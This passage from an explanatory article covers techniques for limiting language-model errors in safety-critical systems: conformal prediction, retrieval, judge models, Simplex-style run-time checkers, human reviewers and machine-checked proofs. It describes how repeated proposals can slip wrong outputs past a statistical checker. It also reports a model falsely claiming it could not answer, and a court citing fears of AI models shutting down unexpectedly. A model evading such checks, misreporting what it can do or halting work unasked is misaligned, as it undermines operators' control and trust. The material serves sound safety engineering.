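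*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) states the guarantee as

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where Y is the correct answer and C(X) is the set that the system keeps. If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. The chance that it is among the lowest 950 is 95%.

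The guarantee limits how often the system excludes the correct answer, but not how many wrong ones it includes, so a poor model will often produce long lists. Very low error rates also require many labelled cases. With α at 1 in 10,000, developers need at least 9,999 cases, because with fewer the rule keeps every possible answer.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a version for free text by Mohri and Hashimoto. Their method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each one a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold. The developers choose the threshold so that, for example, at least 95% of the edited answers contain no false claim. An answer with every claim deleted counts as a success, so the guarantee doesn't limit how much true information the method deletes. Deletion can also be dangerous, for example if it removes "after the pump stops" but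 leaves "open the drain". Later methods try to keep related steps together, but someone must specify which steps depend on which.

The 95% is also an average across all questions. Suppose 90% of questions are routine and 10% come from emergencies. If the system includes the correct answer for 99% of routine questions and 59% of emergency questions, the overall rate is 95% and the guarantee holds. Developers can get a separate guarantee for each class of answer by setting a threshold within each class, as *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) explains. Applying the same idea to emergencies would require enough labelled examples from emergencies, which are often the hardest to collect.

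The guarantee lapses if conditions change, because the new cases no longer come from the same source as the old ones. This can happen even if users keep asking the same questions. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models whose temperature or number format changed after developers had set the threshold. The systems were substantially less reliable under the new settings than tests under the original settings had indicated.

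### Documents, databases and calculators

A system can also get evidence from outside the model. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. Two charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, show the effect of web search on gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model:

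| Benchmark | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, questions about concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, questions about objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Rates were higher in real use. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the same model's claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. On the harder questions in *HalluHard*, search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, but the rate was still 30%.

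OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts chosen because models often get them wrong. The comparison is between models, so it doesn't show how much search contributed.

Retrieval fails if the software finds the wrong document. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave questions to two models with different supporting material:

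| Material supplied | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All the relevant material | 92.6% right | 94.8% right |
| None | 31.6% right | 44.6% right |
| Irrelevant material | 20.0% right | 20.4% right |

Irrelevant material was worse than no material. A manual for an earlier version of a pump could be even worse, because it looks relevant. Fraunhofer IKS warns that large collections can mix vetted information with outdated or incomplete documents.

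A model can also misread the right document. Kumar and colleagues describe a system that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, one of which gave a range of prices per square foot. The system abstained, which looked cautious, but its claim that it couldn't determine the cost from the passages was false.

If two documents conflict, a model may choose one and sound certain. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a detector that combines three measures, each from 0 to 1: agreement between repeated answers (A), stability when the question is reworded (P), and the share of the answer's words that appear in the sources (C). It blocks an answer if

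1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55

When sources conflicted, the detector let through wrong answers to seven out of ten questions for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The models kept repeating the answer they had copied from one source, so even the lowest values among these errors, 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, give a score of 0.54, just below the threshold for flagging an answer. Instructing the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient removed these errors, but they then declined one in ten questions they could have answered. The test was small and the models are old, but a document search can easily create this kind of conflict by returning two versions of the same manual.

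An ordinary program is a better source than text for numbers and fixed records. The model can send a calculation to a calculator or request a torque value from a database. The calculator won't make arithmetic mistakes, but the model might send it 26 bar instead of 2.6, or request the value for the wrong bolt. The model can also miscopy a correct result into its answer, which developers can prevent by having the software display the value directly.

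### Checking citations

A program can check that a cited document exists by looking it up in a catalogue, but checking that the document supports the claim is harder. One shortcut is to convert the claim and the document into lists of numbers and measure how similar they are. This can fail because a false claim may differ from its source only slightly, as "50 mg" does from "5 mg". *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) found that the method had no false alarms on one dataset but blocked every true answer on another, where false answers closely resembled the sources.

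Language models do better when they can read the entire source. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models full decisions from New York's highest court and 3,396 claims about them. Some claims were accurate, some contradicted the decision, and others added something the decision didn't mention. The models wrongly accepted between 3.5% and 19.2% of the unsupported claims. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate. It may have been helped by having extracted the real examples that the researchers used as patterns for the claims.

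On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the claims that contradicted the decision and 15.4% of those it didn't address. They rejected only 2.2% of the accurate claims. Claims that added an invented reference to another case were the hardest to catch. Models also accepted claims that were true in general but absent from the decision. A checker could similarly approve a common maintenance step that a machine's manual leaves out, perhaps because it would damage that machine.

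Older figures for legal questions are much worse. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which public chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 88% of questions about US federal cases. Those models are now obsolete, but filings by prominent law firms still contained invented material in April 2026.

### A second model as judge

A model can judge other kinds of answer as well, but it needs the right evidence. Kumar and colleagues asked three models to find unsupported claims, with and without the source documents. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false claims caught and the share of true claims accepted, was 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. A judge that cost at least ten times as much did not make up for a missing source.

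The judge may not need the whole document. In another of their tests, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors that a judge found with all of it. But the software still has to select the right 11%, which is the same retrieval problem as before.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared GPT-6 Sol with models that only choose between fixed verdicts. These were three of the results for answers based on supplied documents:

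| Judge | False answers missed | True answers blocked | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% |
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% |

The judges' overall scores are almost identical, but in service GPT-6 Sol would interrupt an operator constantly, while Perplexity Decider would let through almost a third of the false answers. The researchers asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict without an explanation, so it might do better with more time to reason.

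Judges also differ in the errors they can recognise. On one set of reasoning problems, jev missed 81% of the contradictions. Combining judges can help. Liu and colleagues let the best of the cheaper models decide and passed the cases it was least confident about to others. This improved balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points on three of the five types of error, and it matched or beat GPT-6 Sol at 1% to 3% of the cost. They chose the best settings using the test data, so the gains are somewhat overstated.

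Some systems send the judge's criticism back to the first model and ask it to revise the answer. Kumar and colleagues found that this can make the answer worse if the judge lacks the relevant information. In their instruction-following test, outputs initially met 84% of the requirements. After criticism from a judge that couldn't see the requirements, they met 70%. When the model was asked to revise its answer without any criticism, they met 87%.

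### What gets through in 10,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 2% are wrong. A detector catches 90% of the wrong answers and blocks 5% of the right ones:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 180 | 490 |
| Delivered | 20 | 9,310 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 |

The share of delivered answers that are wrong falls from 2% to about 0.2%. This is a large improvement for an advisory system, but 73% of the detector's alarms are false. An operator who finds that most blocked answers were correct may start to ignore the warnings.

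In the earlier pressure valve example, the model could cause a dangerous failure on at most one demand in 370, or 27 in 10,000. Twenty wrong answers would meet that limit if blocking an answer is always safe. A SIL 3 function may fail on at most 10 demands in 10,000, so the detector would have to catch at least 95% of the errors, even if the sensor and valve never failed. For SIL 4, which allows one failure, it would have to catch 99.5%.

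The developer would also have to prove that the detector catches 90% of errors. A test with 10,000 answers contains only 200 wrong ones, so if the detector catches 180 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 86% to 94%. It would then miss between 12 and 28 errors per 10,000 answers, and 28 would exceed the limit. The estimate also applies only to errors like those in the test. If more of the errors in service are falsehoods that the model repeats consistently, a detector based on disagreement will catch a smaller share of them.

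If their errors were independent, two detectors with these same error rates would together let through only two wrong answers but block about 956 right ones. More wrong answers would get through if the errors were correlated. A single detector with GPT-6 Sol's measured rates would let through about 12 wrong answers and block about 2,800 right ones.

Whether the detector makes the system safer depends on what happens after it blocks an answer. If the machine can stop safely, only the 20 errors that get past the detector matter. But if the system has to act, for example by opening a valve, a blocked answer is also a failure. The system would then fail on 690 of the 10,000 demands, compared with 200 without the detector.

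## System designs that limit what a wrong output can do

Engineers can use a component they don't trust if one they do trust limits its actions. In the usual design, a model proposes an action, a simple program checks the proposal against a safe range, and a conventional controller takes over if the proposal fails. This can keep a machine safe even if the model is often wrong, but only if engineers can specify the safe range and the machine has a safe fallback. Otherwise a person has to check the proposals, and people tend to miss errors in work that is usually right.

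### Proposal, check and fallback

Engineers call this design run-time assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. *GURU*, which applies run-time assurance to teams of AI agents, also lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft. The design suits machine learning because engineers can't yet fully verify realistic learned systems in advance, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

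Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, state the conditions under which the design is safe. Let S(x) be the set of safe actions when the machine is in state x, and let Ver(x, a) be the checker's verdict on a proposed action a. They assume that:

- if Ver(x, a) is true, then a is in S(x), so the checker never passes an unsafe action, though it may reject safe ones;
- the machine starts in a state where the conventional controller has a safe action, and taking that action always leads to another such state;
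- the machine stays within the conditions for which engineers have established both of these properties.

If the checker rejects a proposal, the system can send the model the limit that the proposal broke and request one more. If the second proposal also fails, the conventional controller acts. The machine carries out a proposal from the model only if it has passed the check, so that action is safe by the first assumption, and the controller's action is safe by the second. This safety proof requires no assumptions about the model, so it holds even if the model hallucinates or changes its answer on every run.

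The check must also leave time for the fallback to work. A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 55 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 60 metres ahead, the checker and the brakes have less than 0.2 seconds to react. If the model hasn't proposed anything by the deadline, the conventional controller has to act without it.

An instruction to behave safely is not a checker, because the same untrusted model has to follow it. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* quotes a comparison of such instructions to "a fox guarding the henhouse".

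### An infusion pump

In an invented example, a model sets the rate at which a pump gives a patient a sedative. The permitted dose is 0.1 to 0.5 mg per kilogram of body weight per hour. For a 70 kg patient, a checker that enforces this range accepts any rate from 7 to 35 mg/h. The correct rate for this patient is 10 mg/h.

| Model's proposal | Checker | What the patient gets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mg/h | Passes | The correct dose |
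| 300 mg/h | Blocks | The last accepted rate, while an alarm calls a nurse |
| 30 mg/h | Passes | Three times the correct dose |

The checker limits the harm a wrong answer can do by stopping the worst error, but it can't detect the smaller one, because 30 mg/h would be right for some other patient of the same weight.

Engineers can add tighter limits, such as allowing the rate to rise by at most 20% at each decision, which would block a jump from 10 to 30. But six 20% increases would still take the rate from 10 to almost 30, so engineers would also need to limit the total dose over several hours. The checker could block every wrong rate only if it could calculate the right one, and then the pump wouldn't need the model.

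The checker also depends on its own inputs. If a nurse types the patient's weight as 170 kilograms instead of 70, the permitted range becomes 17 to 85 mg/h. The checker then blocks the correct rate and passes a rate of 80 mg/h.

Checkers for vehicles have the same limitation. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), they usually test for collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is feasible, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. A car could make a series of safe turns and run out of charge before its destination. In the voice-control experiment in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, all four models responded to "Please speed up" by choosing to change to the left lane. A collision check would allow this whenever the lane was clear, even if the driver did not want to change lanes.

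### When the checker can be wrong

Bansal and colleagues assume that the checker never passes an unsafe action. Many real checkers use noisy measurements or statistical tests and sometimes do. Letting the model try again can then be dangerous, as Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe proposals, all the proposals are unsafe, and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k proposals gets through is

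1 − 0.95ᵏ

If a test wrongly accepts each incorrect proposal with an independent probability of 5%, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40% for 10 incorrect proposals and 92% for 50. Repeated attempts are enough to get a wrong output past the test, even if the model isn't trying to defeat it.

The remedy is for the checker to work out the whole set of permitted actions before it receives any proposal. The risk is then the chance that this set contains an unsafe action, which doesn't grow with the number of proposals. The pump's checker works this way, so if the patient's weight is correct, the permitted range is the same for every proposal.

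Wan and colleagues prove a limit on the total risk over T decisions:

P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

Here αₜ is the highest chance that the permitted set at decision t contains an unsafe action, and η is the chance that the engineers' safety argument for the fallback and the limits fails. A pump that makes a decision every minute makes 1,440 a day. If each αₜ is one in a million and η is one in 10,000, the bound for the day is 0.00154, or about 1 in 650. A checker that makes frequent decisions therefore needs an extremely low error rate per decision.

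The formula has no term for the model, so a supplier can replace the model without invalidating the bound, as long as the model has no other way to control the machine. Developers would still have to test whether the new model is useful, but they wouldn't have to repeat thousands of trials to show that the system is safe.

### Moving the safety burden to the checker

Safety standards allow conventional parts to supervise an AI component, so developers can apply the strictest methods to the checker, the conventional controller, and the sensors and valves these parts use.

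The checker has to be independent of the model. If both run on the same computer, one crash can disable both, and if both rely on the same faulty sensor, the checker may fail to detect the model's mistake. If the two aren't independent enough, IEC 61508 would apply the strictest level to the model as well. According to Bansal and colleagues, certification standards also prohibit the safety layer from using machine-learning outputs that it can't verify. The researchers propose an exception for functions such as lane detection, which neither feeds the obstacle detector that the safety layer monitors nor depends on it.

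A more accurate model still makes the system safer in practice, even though the worst-case bound doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. If the checker misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000, a model that makes one a day will get one through about every 1,000 days, and a model that makes one a year will get one through about every 1,000 years. How often the model makes dangerous proposals also determines whether IEC 61508's per-demand or per-hour targets apply to the checker.

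### Tasks without a safe range

Advice such as "Restart the pump once the pressure looks normal" gives no numerical range for a program to check. Designers can make some advice checkable by having the model fill in fixed fields. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice, the model proposes an action as a structured record, and a separate program tests the record in stages and reports the first stage it fails. The benchmark's documentation describes it as an evaluation tool, not a certified protection layer. Statistical detectors can examine free text, but they make errors, so they don't satisfy the assumption that the checker is always right.

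Diagnosis is difficult because patients who need opposite treatments can look the same. A stroke may come from a clot or from bleeding, and a drug that dissolves clots can save one patient and kill the other. Wan and colleagues prove that in such cases

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the chance that the checker permits something unsafe, β is the chance that it fails to permit something useful, and δ measures how well the available data distinguish the two conditions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Without a brain scan, δ might be close to 0. A checker with an α of 1% could then approve a useful treatment at most 1% of the time. If a scan raised δ to 0.95, the limit would be 96%. Designers need a better measurement here, and neither a better model nor a cleverer checker can replace it.

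In perception, the checker needs its own way to see. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier system, Perception Simplex, that supervises a car's neural network with a conventional obstacle detector based on lidar, which measures distances with lasers. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the software. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, the detector would be certain to see an obstacle 0.7 metres tall from 30 metres away. The car would then have to drive slowly enough to stop within that distance. The detector can tell that something is there but not what it is, so it couldn't catch a misread speed limit. Its only possible response is to bring the car to a complete stop, which could itself cause a crash on a motorway.

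Some machines cannot stop safely. An infusion pump can usually pause a sedative for a short time, but if the pump stops delivering a drug that maintains blood pressure, the patient may die within minutes. Continuing at the last accepted rate is safe only until the patient's condition changes. A pump delivering this kind of drug needs a conventional controller that can keep treating the patient, perhaps less well than the model would, until a doctor arrives.

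### The human reviewer as a component

When a program can't check a model's output, designers often have a person check it. That person is also part of the safety system and has a failure rate. People tend to accept an automated system's output and overlook what is missing from it, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that announced important events but missed a few. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, while students without an aid noticed 97% of them.

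Experience reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI. They gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time and very experienced ones about 45%. Neither study used a language model, but the fluent explanations such models can give for wrong answers seem unlikely to make reviewers more sceptical.

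If reviewers catch 60% of a model's errors, an error rate of 1 in 100 falls only to 1 in 250. For a tenfold reduction, the difference between one integrity level and the next, they would have to catch 90%. Catching that many may become harder as models improve, because reviewers who rarely see an error may check less carefully.

Designers can measure reviewers' performance by planting known errors. If reviewers catch all 300 planted errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on their miss rate is 1%, provided the real errors are similar to the planted ones. Designers can also ask reviewers to record their own answer before they see the model's, which makes the two answers more independent but means the model saves reviewers less work. Neither method helps if a reviewer has only one second to intervene.

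In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) analysed how engineers use language models as tools and found risks in both the models' behaviour and people's interactions with them. They recommend validation practices and training for engineers, but say researchers still need to test whether these measures work. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn that engineers may also reject useful output without good reason. They classify uses by how independently the model acts, how much an error matters, and how easily someone can inspect the result.

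### Drafting hazard analyses and code

Using a model offline gives reviewers time to check its output. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a tool that divides hazard analysis into stages. The model first turns a short account of a system into a fuller description and a list of requirements, which engineers review. It then proposes hazards, using safety documents that the software retrieves. In a small test on a factory where people and machines work together, the tool produced a better list of hazards than an ordinary language model and took less of the experts' time than the usual workshops. But its list was less complete than the one experts produced alone.

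Since reviewers may not notice the missing hazards, experts could write their own list first and use the model's list to look for gaps.

Engineers can check some of a model's drafts with conventional software. In *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems*, Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) use a model to extract the signals that a car's code sends and receives. A conventional program then checks that each signal exists in the manufacturer's catalogue. The model also describes the code as a sequence of events, and another program tests that sequence against rules, such as a requirement that the car detect a pedestrian before it brakes. The paper illustrates this with three faulty designs, in which the car accelerates when it detects a pedestrian, waits for a signal from a lidar it doesn't have, or brakes before detecting anyone.

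This method has a weakness because the rules test the model's description rather than the code itself. If the code accelerates but the model writes "brake", the design still passes.

Standards address such errors through tool qualification, in which developers show that they can rely on a tool. Under ISO 26262, carmakers consider whether a tool's mistake could introduce an error into the product or hide one, and how likely later steps are to catch the mistake. If they have high confidence that later steps will catch it, they don't have to qualify the tool. Carmakers can therefore use an unqualified model to write code if they can justify their confidence that later steps will catch its mistakes.

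A model can also write a program that later runs without it. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, which lets AI agents operate laboratory and factory equipment. The software for each device lists the safety limits it enforces. In one test, Claude learned to align a laser by trial and error, then wrote a deterministic script that could repeat the procedure without the model. Engineers can test and freeze such a script as they would other software.

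The standard doesn't remove the need for experts. When foam in protein samples caused errors, a safety limit on the equipment wouldn't have revealed the cause. Researchers at the drug company Genentech had to guide Claude to see that the problem was physical and not a software bug.

### Proofs that a machine checks

The strongest check on code is a formal proof that it has a stated property. A model can write the proof, and a small program called a proof checker checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that hallucination hardly matters in such proofs because the proof checker rejects an invalid one and the model has to try again. Repeated attempts don't increase the chance of accepting a wrong result, as they can with a statistical test, because a correct proof checker never accepts an invalid proof.

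These proofs used to take too long for most projects. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and had to patch some of them before it could complete the proofs. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

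All the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it many unusual inputs. These tests can find crashes but can't rule them out. The new proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes for 239 of these test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For any such input, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition the programmer wrote into the code, such as "the rate is at most 35".

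The proofs don't show that the libraries give correct results. A program that calculated a dose of 30 mg/h instead of 10 mg/h could satisfy all of these properties. The proofs also cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, so the same guarantee doesn't extend to other functions or processors.

Every such proof also rests on unproved assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation lists the assumptions behind another set of machine-checked proofs, for a virtual RISC-V processor called SP1. These include the assumptions that the proof checker's core works correctly, that the program that extracts the design for checking does too, and that the researchers translated the official processor specification accurately. If the translation contains a mistake, the proof can be valid but describe the wrong processor.

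Even so, this is a much better basis for trust than a reviewer's impression of the code. It could also strengthen run-time assurance. For example, engineers could have a model write a checker for the pump and a proof that the checker never allows a rate outside the permitted range. They would still have to choose the range themselves.

### Where should developers draw the line?

Some specialists would keep language models out of safety functions, at least for now. Ludvigsen would avoid them in some situations and also suggests surrounding them with other systems. He argues that rule-based AI, which gives only the answers its programmers have allowed, would avoid most of their weaknesses. He also claims that language models can write only the simplest programs, but he relies on studies from 2022 and 2023 that recent progress has made outdated. His concern about unpredictable output doesn't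 depend on those studies. *GURU* reports that the US nuclear regulator, in an assessment, expects physics-based models to be used in roles that matter for safety.

Others accept language models if separate programs check their outputs. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, treats the model as an opaque component and relies on monitors that can filter forbidden text, enforce safety rules and try to predict violations before they happen. He would let language models help with the predictions, but insists that engineers build and enforce the monitors with formal methods. He also argues that certification would have to accept evidence collected while a system is running. Monitoring is a reasonable approach for tasks like setting a pump's rate, where engineers can write down a safe range, but it offers less for diagnosis and open advice, where nobody has a formal rule to enforce.

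Developers have also named uses for which they consider their own models too unreliable. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the US military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He argued that current AI is not reliable enough for them and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. He accepted partly autonomous weapons, however, and said that fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence.

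The department said it would work only with companies that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that using current models in such weapons would endanger soldiers and civilians. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version of the designation as unlawful retaliation. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

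Anthropic worries that a model will attack the wrong target, while the appeals court's majority cited the Pentagon's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Run-time assurance can't fully address either concern. A checker could confine a weapon to a permitted area and time, but it couldn't reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, and people may die if it stops a system that troops depend on. The court ruled on whether the designation was reasonable and did not decide whether the models are reliable enough to choose targets.
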